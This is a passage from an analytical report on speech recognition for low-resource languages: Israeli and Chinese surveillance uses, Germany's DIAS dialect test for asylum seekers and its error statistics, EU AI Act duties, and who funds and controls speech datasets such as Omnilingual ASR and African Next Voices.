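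A large language model works on text, so calls must first be transcribed. Unit 8200 already had smaller models that transcribed spoken Arabic, translated it into Hebrew and searched it for keywords. Sources said that the army used such models to find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Commanders in the West Bank who knew no Arabic could read the results and choose people to arrest. One source described a commander who simply wanted "100 arrests per month". The army can hold Palestinians without charge or trial for renewable six-month terms, so a vague suspicion may be enough to detain someone.

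In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200 had begun using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store the calls of millions of people, with a goal of "a million calls an hour". Previously, it had been able to store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Leaked documents suggested that the Israeli military kept 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. One person working full time would need about 100,000 years to listen to that much audio, but it is not publicly known how much of the data was speech or how much belonged to Unit 8200.

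Several intelligence sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by detecting planned attacks. Others said it helped the army plan airstrikes in Gaza and find excuses for arrests in the West Bank. The army says it acts within international law and that professionals check its tools for accuracy. Most of the sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't verify what they say about particular arrests. The main outline is much better supported, because the model's project leader described it in a public lecture and Microsoft later confirmed parts of the reporting on storage. In March 2025 it was still unclear whether the army had started using the large model.

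### What Microsoft withdrew

Microsoft (2025) announced an outside review on 15 August and said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. On 25 September its president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. These findings are hard to reconcile with the army's earlier denial that Microsoft stored or processed data for it.

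The withdrawal was limited. A Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cited intelligence sources who said that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. In 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed that the company still supplied the ministry with other AI services, including language translation. Microsoft also promised stricter reviews before national security contracts and a new way for employees to report concerns. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups had urged the company to do more to avoid contributing to abuses.

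Microsoft deserves some credit for acting against a valuable customer. But its investigators looked only at the company's own records, because it does not open customers' files in such a review, and Smith thanked the Guardian for information Microsoft could not have obtained itself. The contractual ban on mass surveillance was enforced only after insiders talked to journalists, so such a ban is weak protection when the provider can't see what its customer is doing.

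### Prisons, Kurdish and Uyghur

Prisons in the United States openly record most calls except those with lawyers, and companies sell software that transcribes the recordings and searches them for keywords. A prisoner who speaks a language the software can't handle may escape the search, but prison staff may also forbid a language they can't understand.

Turkish prisons required prisoners to phone their families in Turkish unless the prisoner or the relative did not know the language, and officials could check whether this was true. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Nusret Kaya and Others v. Turkey* that these restrictions on calls in Kurdish violated the prisoners' right to respect for family life and correspondence. Kurdish speech recognition might have made the prisons more willing to allow these calls, but only because guards could then have monitored them.

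The Chinese company iFlytek sells speech recognition for Tibetan and Uyghur and has supplied police in Xinjiang with voiceprint equipment, which recognises people by voice. Police there therefore have a supplier that can transcribe Uyghur speech, but the company's sales do not show how many ordinary calls they transcribe. The United States restricted exports to iFlytek in 2019 over abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

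### What false alarms do to innocent speakers

Return to the million calls, and suppose that 100 of them are relevant to an investigation. The software flags 80% of the relevant calls and 1% of the others:

- relevant calls flagged: 0.80 × 100 = 80
- other calls flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- total flagged: 10,079

Only 80 of the 10,079 flagged calls, or about 0.8%, are relevant. Because almost all the calls are innocent, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are relevant calls (100).

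This is still an excellent result for the agency, because one analyst could listen to all the flagged calls in about three months. Without the flags, the work would take 25 analysts a year. But a flag is almost worthless as evidence against a particular caller, because the odds are about 125 to 1 that the call is irrelevant.

Recognition errors make this worse, because a recogniser that confuses more words misses more relevant calls at any given setting. To still find 80 of those calls, the agency must accept less certain matches, which flags more innocent people. The table uses illustrative rates.

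| False-alarm rate | Relevant calls flagged | Other calls flagged | Share of flagged calls that are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% |

If English has the error rates in the first row and a minority language has those in the last row, an innocent speaker of the minority language is 50 times as likely to attract attention as an innocent English speaker. The same could happen within a language to people whose dialect the recogniser handles badly.

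When a call is flagged, the harm to the speaker depends on what happens next. If a competent analyst listens to the call and deletes it, the speaker loses some privacy and will probably never know, but the speaker may lose much more if an officer acts on the transcript alone. Agencies want recognisers for small languages because few of their staff know those languages, so few can catch the errors.

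Israel's use of Arabic translation shows that machine translation can cause errors even when people who know the language are available to check it. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports that the army requires someone who knows Arabic to check translations, but that listening to the original audio takes an extra step. One intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes that relied on incorrect machine translations into Hebrew. According to a longer version of the story in The Durango Herald, officers combine AI output with many other kinds of intelligence, so it is difficult to tell which one caused an error.

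In 2017, a Palestinian builder posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with an Arabic greeting that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. They released him a few hours later, after realising the mistake. His greeting was already written down, but speech must first be transcribed, which adds another chance of error. Mednick and colleagues note that Whisper can even add violent language that nobody spoke.

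Better accuracy would protect people like the builder, but not people who were transcribed correctly and had said something the authorities disliked. An activist who criticises the government on the phone is safer with a worse recogniser. Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the most pressing problem in the West Bank was the vast number of arrests that the models made possible, rather than the models' accuracy.

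### Whether obscurity protects a community

This suggests that some communities may be better off if no machine can recognise their speech. The argument has some force, because when listening is expensive, an agency has to choose its targets and most people's calls go unheard. A community that refuses to help build a recogniser keeps listening expensive for everyone, including agencies it has never heard of.

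The best-known case of a small language protecting secrets also relied on a code. In the Second World War, American Marines sent messages through Navajo speakers because hardly anyone outside the tribe knew the language. They also used ordinary Navajo words to stand for military terms, so a Navajo soldier captured by the Japanese could recognise the words but not work out the messages.

Most minorities also have more to fear from their own state than from a foreign one, and their own state can usually find people who speak the language. It can recruit informers, threaten relatives or send a police officer from a nearby village. It can also learn a great deal without understanding the calls, because phone records show who called whom, when and often from where. Speaking a little-known language protects people better against monitoring of the whole population than against targeted surveillance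 of one activist.

A community also can't count on keeping the protection. Palestinians did not give Unit 8200 any recordings, but the unit controlled enough of the phone network to collect its own. Smaller communities are somewhat safer because their calls provide less training material, though Omnilingual ASR can attempt a new language from a handful of transcribed examples.

Obscurity also leaves the community without automated phone services, searchable archives and dictation. For an endangered language in a democracy that leaves its speakers alone, this loss probably outweighs any protection from surveillance. For Uyghur speakers in Xinjiang, the loss may be worth accepting if no recogniser exists, but one already does. They would gain more from end-to-end encryption, which keeps anyone on the network from hearing a call in any language and doesn't require speakers to give up dictation.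 Encryption can't help if the police seize the phone or ban the app.

### Whether open weights add to the risk

Besides surveillance, Keren and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "unwanted moderation", which is less serious but may affect many more people. Once software can transcribe the speech in a video, a platform can search the transcript for banned words and remove the video. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* describes plans for AI moderation in 98% of the languages people use online. The board, which reviews Meta's decisions, expects moderation in low-resource languages to improve but warns that the approach requires gathering more data.

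Speakers of these languages have reason both to want moderation and to fear it. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study based on interviews with 22 experts on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, notes that companies often lack a financial reason to invest in less profitable markets. A threat in Quechua may stay online because nobody at the company understands it. If the company relies on a poor speech recogniser, it may instead remove a harmless video and have nobody who can judge the appeal.

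Keren and colleagues recommend "participatory governance" and continuing dialogue, instead of one-time transfers of technology, to protect against surveillance. But publishing open weights is a one-time transfer, and Meta can't switch off a ministry's copy the way Microsoft switched off cloud services.

The usual reply is that states can build their own tools, which is convincing for the richest ones. The United States had a working method by 2016, and Israel called up reservists who worked for technology companies. Keeping Omnilingual ASR private would have done little to hinder agencies in such states.

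It is less convincing for a provincial police force, a militia or the government of a poor country, none of which could have collected 4.3 million hours of audio. They can now start from Meta's model and improve it cheaply. For Central Kurdish, Keren and colleagues further trained the smallest version of the simpler CTC model on 9.1 hours of transcribed speech, which cut its character error rate from 15.3% to 5.8%. One speaker could probably transcribe nine hours of audio in a few weeks, and training a model of this size takes about an hour on 32 graphics processors, which anyone can rent. The test recordings were probably clearer than a tapped phone call, but Babel showed that keyword search can work with far higher error rates.

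Open weights also help people avoid surveillance. A village archive can run the model on its own computer, without sending its recordings to a company that might keep them or have to hand them to a government. If Meta offered the recogniser only as an online service, it could cut off an abusive ministry, but it would also receive every recording the archive transcribed.

Open release therefore adds little to what the most powerful agencies can do, but probably helps weak or local ones more. That risk seems worth taking for Catalan but hard to justify for a language whose speakers are hiding from the police. Meta could have treated some of the 1,600 languages differently. It could have asked speakers with reason to fear their government whether they wanted their language in the public version, and trained that version without the languages of those who refused. The model might still have produced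 poor transcripts of an excluded language, using what it had learned from others, but searching the calls would have taken more work.

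## Inferring identity and origin from a voice

A voice recording contains information that a transcript leaves out. Speaker recognition software estimates who is talking, and dialect identification software estimates where the person learned to talk. Neither needs to transcribe what the person says, so both can be used on people whose language no speech recogniser covers. Software can pick out their voice on a phone line, or an official can doubt that they are Syrian because of a computer's report on their accent.

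### Comparing a voice with stored models

Both kinds of software begin by turning a recording into a short list of numbers. One well-known method starts from a model of how speech sounds on average across many speakers, then works out how the new recording departs from it:

*M* = *m* + *Tw*

Here *m* describes average speech, *M* describes the speech in the recording, and *T* contains the main ways recordings differ from one another, which the program learned from examples. The list *w*, called an i-vector, gives the size of each difference. It usually has a few hundred numbers, which reflect the speaker's throat and speaking habits but also the accent and the quality of the phone line.

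A voiceprint is such a list stored under a person's name. To check a new recording, the software compares its list with the stored one and reports a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. False matches add up when police search a large collection. If the software wrongly matched one pair of voices in 1,000, comparing a single recording with 70,000 stored voiceprints would produce about 70 false matches.

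For dialect identification, developers combine recordings of many speakers into one model per dialect. The software scores how well the new recording fits each model, and typically converts the scores *s* into percentages:

P(dialect *k*) = exp(*s_k*) / Σ exp(*s_j*)

The software's percentages for each dialect add up to 100%, however badly the recording fits. Suppose a speaker scores 4 for Gulf Arabic, 2 for Levantine and 1 for Maghrebi, which gives 84% Gulf, 11% Levantine and 4% Maghrebi. Someone whose dialect has no model might fit all three poorly, scoring 1, −1 and −2, but would get the same percentages. Developers can add a category for other dialects, but the software then has to learn what speech outside its list sounds like.

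### Police voiceprints in China

In 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that the Chinese police had been building a national voiceprint database since 2012. Police in Anhui, a pilot province, had collected 70,000 voiceprints by 2015. That collection was far smaller than the national police collections of more than a billion faces and 40 million people's DNA. But the police linked each voiceprint to an identity number, which they could use to look up the person's ethnicity, home address and hotel stays.

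Officers took voice samples, along with fingerprints and DNA, from people they suspected of even minor offences and from people they did not suspect of anything. Police bureaus in Xinjiang bought collection equipment in 2016, and passport applicants there had to give a voice sample. Police in Zhengzhou, far outside the region, collected samples from Uyghur migrants.

The speech technology company iFlytek was the designated supplier of this equipment in Xinjiang and Anhui. With a telephone company, it also set up a pilot system in Anhui that monitored live calls for particular voices. According to a Chinese news report, the system recognised the voice of a known fraudster who was telling a woman how to transfer her money, and the police cut off the call. Stopping fraud is a benefit, but the same system could identify an activist who had borrowed a friend's phone.

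An expert told Human Rights Watch that such a system could search at most 50 phone lines at once for one voice. Computers are much faster now, so this limit is almost certainly out of date. Voiceprints may be less reliable for minorities, because software trained mostly on Mandarin speakers could mistake a feature that many Uyghurs share for one that distinguishes an individual. Human Rights Watch wanted companies to publish accuracy tests that covered minority languages. A false match is especially dangerous in China, where courts convict more than 99% of defendants.

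These findings describe China up to 2017, and the present size of the database is unclear.

### Germany's dialect test for asylum seekers

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used a dialect identification tool called DIAS since 2017. Manzotti, in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin*, traces the tool partly to the scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian. The agency uses DIAS at the start of the asylum procedure on applicants over 14 who have no valid passport or whose papers look doubtful.

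BAMF's staff tutorial, *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), explains how to use the system. A staff member types in the applicant's file number and the number of an office phone, and the system rings that phone. An interpreter passes on the instructions. After a tone, the applicant takes the receiver and speaks for at least two minutes, usually describing a picture in their mother tongue. The staff member ends the recording with the hash key and waits for the result. If the report marks the recording as too short or too noisy, the staff member should repeat the recording. Otherwise, the staff member sends the report to the applicant's file with one click.

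DIAS has models of five Arabic dialect groups (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf) and of Dari and Farsi, the varieties of Persian spoken in Afghanistan and Iran. According to Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), DIAS uses i-vectors, the frequency of different speech sounds and some analysis of syntax. A report might give 85% Gulf, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. These scores mean that the Gulf model fits the applicant's speech much better than the others do, not that there is an 85% chance that the applicant comes from the Gulf. An official reads the report before the asylum interview and prepares questions about the applicant's origin. If the report conflicts with the applicant's account, the applicant can respond in the interview.

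No linguist rechecks the result, according to BAMF's *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022), a reply to a freedom of information request. If doubts remain after the interview, the agency may order an expert report, for which the applicant records about 30 minutes of new speech. The agency keeps DIAS recordings for ten years after the case ends. It has used its own anonymised samples to train the Arabic models. A German draft law of June 2026 would let migration authorities train AI systems on the personal data they collect.

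### What the recognition rate measures

Most public figures on DIAS come from the German government's answers to questions in parliament. The table combines figures from the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (August 2022) and *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (November 2023) with later figures from *Registration of the asylum application* (Riemer, Rau and Schalast, 2026).

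| Period | Uses of DIAS | Reports not supporting the applicant's claim | Recognition rate for Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,923 | 21% | about 80% |
| 2021 | 15,052 | 22% | not given |
| 2022 | 29,632 | 22% | about 85% |
| First half of 2023 | 22,947 | 19% | about 87% |
| First half of 2024 | 2,431 | 9% | not given |

Riemer and colleagues put the Arabic rate at about 80% as late as August 2022, but the government's answer from that month gives 85%.

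The recognition rate is the share of test recordings that the software assigns to the right dialect. The government measures it across all the Arabic dialects together, which could hide a low rate for one of them. In 2022 the Levantine model had 6,680 training recordings and the Iraqi model only 1,158. The rate was 73% for Dari and Farsi and 78% for Pashto. The agency added the Pashto model in July 2022 and stopped using it in April 2023, but kept the lower-scoring Dari and Farsi models.

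These additions probably explain why the agency's uses of DIAS rose from 7,808 in the first half of 2022 to nearly 22,000 in the second. The drop to 2,431 uses in early 2024 is harder to explain, because first-time asylum applications fell by only about 30% that year.

*KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) reports an outside evaluation in which DIAS identified 86% of dialects correctly, compared with just under 77% for human experts. Tobias Bocklet of the technical university in Nuremberg presented the figures at a BAMF event in June 2024. Two years later, the university had still not published the evaluation, so outsiders can't check the result. Software may well beat experts on short clips, but the comparison would be unfair if the experts heard only two minutes of speech, since they normally work with about 30. It would also matter whether the test speakers had moved between countries,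 as many refugees have.

### Yemeni, Sudanese and Kurdish speakers

The government's 2022 answer also gives results by nationality. The table shows the share of reports that did not support the applicant's claim.

| Nationality | 2020 | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 11% | 5% | 3% |
| Syria | 27% | 31% | 29% |
| Egypt | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Yemen | too few cases | 9% | 72% |
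| Sudan | 36% | 46% | 71% |
| All | 21% | 22% | 24% |

DIAS has no model of Yemeni or Sudanese Arabic. The closest fit for a Yemeni applicant may be Gulf Arabic, which an official could accept as near enough, while the closest for a Sudanese applicant may be Egyptian, which points to a country where the applicant may never have lived. If none of its modelled dialects fits, the report should read "other dialect", which neither supports nor contradicts a claim to come from Yemen.

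The government gave percentages only for groups of at least ten people, without giving the size of each group. The unrounded percentages for early 2022 could represent as few as 13 of 18 Yemenis and 12 of 17 Sudanese, though the groups may have been several times larger. If Yemenis had the same rate as everyone else, a result of at least 13 out of 18 would occur by chance about once in 50,000 times.

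The agency had retrained its models in 2021, and a change in how the software or the staff treated Gulf Arabic could explain the 2022 jump among Yemenis. They probably didn't start lying more that year. Missing models can't be the whole problem, though, because Egyptians had their own model and still did badly.

Kurdish speakers from Syria and Iraq face a similar difficulty. The government planned a Kurdish model in 2022, but Kurdish was still not listed in June 2026. BAMF says it tests only people who speak one of the listed dialects. But as Juliane Beck points out on Verfassungsblog, staff use DIAS because they are unsure where the applicant's speech comes from. A Kurdish speaker who takes the test in Arabic may have an accent that fits none of the models.

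Some errors are easy to spot. Nicolas Chevreux, who advises asylum seekers, most of them Afghans, told Mrkaja that Vietnamese had appeared in some of the analyses. This is probably because DIAS contains background models of 19 other languages, including Vietnamese, to help it rule out speech it isn't meant to classify. An official will probably ignore "Vietnamese" in an Afghan's file, but "Egyptian" in a Sudanese applicant's file looks believable.

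### Dialects that cross borders

Even a perfect dialect test could not show which country someone comes from if people in several countries speak the same dialect. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories. An official at BAMF, Germany's migration office, gave the example of Daraa, a Syrian city near the Jordanian border, where people on both sides speak alike. The difference mattered for asylum claims because, at the time, Syrians usually received protection, while Germany treated Jordan as safe.

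A correct result can also count against a truthful person when a dialect crosses a border. In the far east of Syria, for example, many people speak a dialect close to Iraqi Arabic. This may be one reason why about 30% of reports on people who said they were Syrian did not support their claims, although the software has more training recordings for Levantine Arabic than for anything else. Another possible reason is that people from elsewhere had the most to gain by claiming to be Syrian. The official figures can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

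Manzotti objects more generally that speech shows where and among whom a person has lived, whereas nationality is a legal status. A Syrian who grew up in Cairo may sound Egyptian and still be Syrian. Manzotti would instead ask about birthplace, the parents' nationality and attempts to obtain documents.

Mark Liberman, a linguist, directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplied most of the recordings used to train DIAS. He told Mrkaja that dialects have no sharp boundaries, that people often mix them, and that he would want a well-documented evaluation before trusting the software. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, he calls drawing clear lines between Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless", but stresses that he is no expert on these languages. He seems to be right about Dari and Iranian Persian, which blend into each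 other, but wrong about Pashto, a separate language that Persian speakers can't normally understand.

AlgorithmWatch also reports that European Digital Rights, a privacy group, puts DIAS in the same category as software that claims to detect sexual orientation, and wants a ban. This comparison is unfair, because people learn to speak from those around them. A strong Moroccan accent is some evidence against a claim to have grown up in Damascus. Accent is much weaker evidence when the dialects are neighbouring or small, or when the speaker has moved.

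### Why a contradicted applicant may be telling the truth

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 applicants are truthful about their origin and 50 are not, and that the report is right 85% of the time for both groups. It then contradicts:

- truthful applicants: 0.15 × 950 = 142.5, or about 143
- untruthful applicants: 0.85 × 50 = 42.5, or about 43

An official who assumed that every contradicted applicant was lying would therefore be wrong about 77% of the time. The report is still informative, because a contradiction raises the chance that an applicant is lying from 5% to 23%.

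The answer depends on how common false claims are. If 400 of the 1,000 applicants were lying, the report would contradict 90 truthful applicants and 340 untruthful ones, so about four in five of those it contradicted would be lying. The real share is unknown. According to figures Mrkaja cites, the agency found evidence against the claimed identity in only about 3% of its searches of applicants' phones. The share of false claims may therefore be low, though most of the searches produced nothing usable.

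In the example with 50 liars, 18.5% of all reports contradict the applicant, close to the official 19% to 24% for 2020 to 2023. This similarity does not show that the example describes Germany. The recognition rate measures only how often dialects are identified correctly, and a correct result can still support a false claim, as when a Jordanian who claims to be Syrian is identified as a Levantine speaker. Staff also record by hand whether a report supports the applicant, and the German government warns that these data have limited reliability.

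The mismatch is clearest in the figures for early 2024. If DIAS was wrong about 14% of dialects and every error contradicted the applicant, 14% of reports would contradict the applicant even if nobody lied. Staff recorded a contradiction in only 9%. Perhaps officials accepted a report as supportive when the expected dialect came second, or that year's applicants were easier to classify. A different mix of applicants could also have caused the fall to 9%, which Riemer and colleagues treat as an improvement in accuracy.

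When members of parliament asked for an error rate, the government replied that there was none, because DIAS gives only an indication. The agency could calculate one by comparing DIAS results with the genuine passports that some applicants produce later. Separate rates for each dialect would show officials when to ignore a DIAS report.

### How much an indication counts

BAMF answers most criticism by saying that a DIAS report is one indication among several, that the interview exists to clear up contradictions, and that internal rules forbid staff to decide a case on the report alone. This is a reasonable defence if a contradiction leads only to a few careful questions. A supportive report can also help a truthful person who has no papers, and until 2023 roughly four in five reports were supportive.

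But an applicant without papers may have little to offer besides a personal account, so the report can weigh heavily. According to Verfassungsblog, the agency could not say precisely how officials weigh the result, and it does not specifically train them against trusting computers too much. Training documents that activists obtained contain no rules for interpreting the percentages. Manzotti adds that officials see the report before they hear the applicant, which may prejudice them. The agency could easily reduce this risk by having interviewers hear the applicant's story before they open the report and ask any extra questions.

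Beck's legal objections rest on three rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights:

- **Data protection (Article 8).** The agency must process data fairly, but it last checked the quality of its training recordings properly in 2023.
- **Non-discrimination (Article 21).** People from border regions and speakers of minority dialects are more likely to get an unreliable report.
- **An effective remedy (Article 47).** Applicants learn too little about DIAS to challenge it properly.

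The objection about remedies seems the strongest. A Sudanese applicant can tell the interviewer that the report is wrong, but has no published error rate for Sudanese Arabic to cite. In 2022, BAMF refused to release its data protection assessment of DIAS, arguing that applicants might use the details to practise a more favourable way of speaking. This is a fair reason to keep some technical details secret, but error rates would not help anyone fake an accent. No court case on DIAS was pending in June 2026, so judges may not rule on these objections soon.

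Other countries may adopt similar tests. The EU's asylum agency plans a common language detection tool as part of a ten-year project. Manzotti expects it to resemble DIAS and fears that border officials will use it within days of a person's arrival. A wrong result could then send someone who has not yet had a full interview into a faster procedure with fewer safeguards.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

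The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets special requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that help authorities examine asylum applications or assess the reliability of evidence in them. This describes DIAS well. The Act also bans software that uses biometric data to deduce certain traits, including race, religion and sexual orientation. Dialect and nationality are not among the listed traits, so the ban probably doesn't cover DIAS.

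DIAS is more naturally read as high-risk under Article 6. The article exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task, but the exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals. Software that assesses one person's likely origin from their voice arguably does so. BAMF might also argue that DIAS is exempt, since "only an indication" sounds much like a preparatory task.

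Searching a database of voiceprints for an unknown speaker is probably high-risk too. The Act largely bans live identification by police in publicly accessible spaces, but a private phone call is unlikely to count as such a space. Software that only confirms that a caller is who they claim to be is not high-risk on that ground.

The high-risk duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For DIAS, they may not apply until August 2030. The 2024 text gives public authorities until then to bring older systems into line, unless somebody significantly changes the design first.

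Once the duties apply, developers must use suitably representative training data and state how accurate the system is. Authorities must tell people that they use it and have a properly trained person oversee it. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask what role the system played. These rules would meet much of Beck's objection about remedies, but the public would see less, because authorities register asylum systems in a closed part of the EU's database. BAMF could publish the Nuremberg evaluation now, without waiting for any of these dates, and add separate error rates for Yemeni and Sudanese speakers.

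## Who gains and who loses under three ways of building a recogniser

A community with ten hours of transcribed speech could give it to Meta, add it to a public dataset, or train its own recogniser and keep both the recordings and the recogniser. The choice affects who earns money from the data and whether anyone can later stop a use that harms speakers.

The table compares a company's open model (Meta's Omnilingual ASR), two projects that rely on grants (African Next Voices and Mozilla's Common Voice), and a community institution (the Māori radio station Te Hiku Media).

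| | Omnilingual ASR | African Next Voices and Common Voice | Te Hiku Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Meta, while partners contribute recordings and labour | Mainly the Gates Foundation for African Next Voices; Mozilla and its donors for Common Voice | Mainly the New Zealand government |
| Who earns money? | Meta's staff, its vendors and the speakers they hired | Universities, local staff, speakers and transcribers; most Common Voice speakers are volunteers | The station's staff, most of them Indigenous |
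| Who decides on uses? | Each user | Each user, despite some stated bans | The station, whose board members the local tribes appoint |
| Who can stop it? | Nobody, once people have downloaded it | Nobody, once people have downloaded it | The station |
| Who carries the risk? | All speakers of the language, including those who never took part | All speakers of the language, including those who never took part | Speakers, and the station if its funding ends |

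### What Meta and its partners get

Meta's *Announcing the Language Technology Partner Program* (2025) invites partners to contribute at least ten hours of transcribed speech, more than 200 written sentences and sets of translations. In return, partners get workshops with Meta's researchers and a promise that Meta will release the resulting models for free, but the announcement offers no payment. Transcribing one hour of speech can take up to 40 hours, according to SFU News' *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages* (2026). Transcribing ten hours of speech could therefore take someone who knows the language well up to ten weeks of full-time work.

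One of Meta's partners is the government of Nunavut, in northern Canada, which agreed to share data in Inuktitut and Inuinnaqtun. Most of Nunavut's voters are Inuit, so their government has a better claim to decide for speakers than ten people hired by a vendor. But it can't take the data back once Meta has released a model trained on it.

Meta's gains are mostly indirect. It says it uses this line of research in its products, and that work on small languages helps it create systems that can "adapt to new situations and learn from experience". Partners also supply transcribed speech that would be hard to buy, and working with UNESCO is good publicity. Meta probably makes little direct profit from the newest languages, since its commercial transcription model covers only about 70 languages. Keren and colleagues say they designed Omnilingual ASR "not as an act of charity" but for mutual benefit,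 which seems a fair description.

Speakers benefit much less evenly. Meta's vendors paid the people they hired. Other speakers of the 1,600 languages got a free recogniser, which is very useful to an archive with a programmer but almost useless to a farmer with an old phone.

### Whether open release redistributes power

Keren and colleagues argue that publishing models on this scale "redistributes the power to innovate" to people who had no part in large-scale AI development. They also acknowledge the danger of extraction, in which outside institutions take language data without returning meaningful benefits. By that definition, Omnilingual ASR is less extractive than a secret model would be, because anyone can get both the models and the recordings Meta commissioned.

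Steven Bird's *Must NLP Be Extractive?* (2024), which Keren and colleagues cite, makes a deeper objection. Bird, who has worked with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, distinguishes about 500 languages with institutions behind them from some 6,500 oral vernaculars, whose speakers use a more widely known "contact language" with outsiders. He thinks that speech recognition should aim at the contact languages, and that work on the vernaculars should start from relationships with their speakers, who may want something different. On this view, Meta can't make a project fair just by giving the result away, because it has already decided what to build.

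Bird is right that a free recogniser may be one nobody asked for. But the interest among the teachers in Liu and colleagues' survey suggests that dividing the world's languages into two groups is a poor guide to what a particular community wants. Bird's argument is stronger against choosing to build a recogniser before talking to speakers than against offering one to those who ask.

The claim about power is easier to test by looking at what people need to use an open model. Gatere, of the small firm C-elo Labs, built live transcription services for Kikuyu and Dholuo from an open NVIDIA model. Without open weights, the firm would have needed the resources of a much larger company. It still needed an engineer who could repair inconsistent spelling, find missing audio files and work out why the Kalenjin model was learning the transcribers' noise markers as words. Gatere also keeps the finished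 models private, so other developers can't build on them.

The small market is a larger obstacle than hardware, since the lightest Omnilingual models run on cheap devices. If an app costs $50,000 a year to maintain and the language has 5,000 speakers, every speaker would have to pay $10 a year to cover the cost. Few companies would try this, so the app needs a grant, government support or a very dedicated volunteer.

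Open release gives developers more power, and speakers benefit if a developer takes an interest in their language. It also gives companies and intelligence agencies the same power, and speakers have no way to refuse.

### What grants have paid for

African Next Voices is a group of projects led by Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria in South Africa and Data Science Nigeria. The Gates Foundation is the main funder and Meta has also contributed, according to the project leaders Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025). Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) reported 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages when the data was released that September. Way With Words' *African Speech Data Is Reaching a New Level*, a blog post by a company that worked on the project, gives a later count of more than 18,000 hours in 24 languages and seven countries.

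The next table gives details of the Kenyan and South African collections and the read speech in Common Voice. Its sources are *AfriVoices-KE*, *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) and Common Voice's *Release live* (2025).

| Collection | Hours | Languages | Pay for speakers | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Next Voices, Kenya | 3,005 | 5 | $16 per accepted hour | CC BY 4.0 |
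| African Next Voices, South Africa | about 3,000 | 7 | Varies by language | CC BY 4.0 |
| Common Voice 24.0 | 38,932 | 289 | Usually none | CC0 |

Marivate and colleagues trained OpenAI's Whisper further on their South African recordings, which cut its word error rate from 223% to 13% in Setswana and from 190% to 12% in Xitsonga. The new recordings also seem to prepare a model for more kinds of speech than an older South African collection of people reading aloud. A model trained on the older collection had a word error rate of 71% on the new recordings, while one trained on the new recordings had a rate of 29% on the older collection.

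#### Who earned the money in Kenya

The Kenyan rate of $16 was for an hour of speech that passed the checks, not for an hour of work. People read about 350 sentences in an hour of raw audio, but an accepted hour took 800 to 1,000 sentences. A reader therefore recorded for 2.3 to 2.9 hours to earn $16, or about $5.60 to $7 per hour of recording. The project says all its rates were above Kenya's minimum wage.

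At $16 an hour, speakers' fees for the whole Kenyan collection would have come to about $48,000, or roughly $10 for each of the 4,677 contributors. By comparison, Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* puts the Gates grant for Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa at $2.2 million. Other local people earned money too. Transcribers got $38 an hour and their reviewers $27, and the project also paid translators, checkers and the community figures who recruited speakers.

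The paid work went mostly to young and educated people. Nearly two thirds of contributors had been to college or university, and the project struggled to recruit anyone over 50. Its recording app often failed on older, cheaper phones. Some people distrusted the project because it asked for identity and phone numbers in order to pay them. Elderly villagers who speak no English may have the most to gain from a voice service, but they were among the least likely to earn money from the recordings or to be heard in them.

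#### Who controls the recordings afterwards

Both African teams added their own restrictions to the CC BY licence. The Kenyan team forbids surveillance, discrimination and exploitation, and the South African team restricts voice cloning. A company could argue that the licence already permits these uses. The Kenyan team also requires users to fill in a request form, so it at least knows who got the data from it, but people who get a copy elsewhere don't have to fill in the form.

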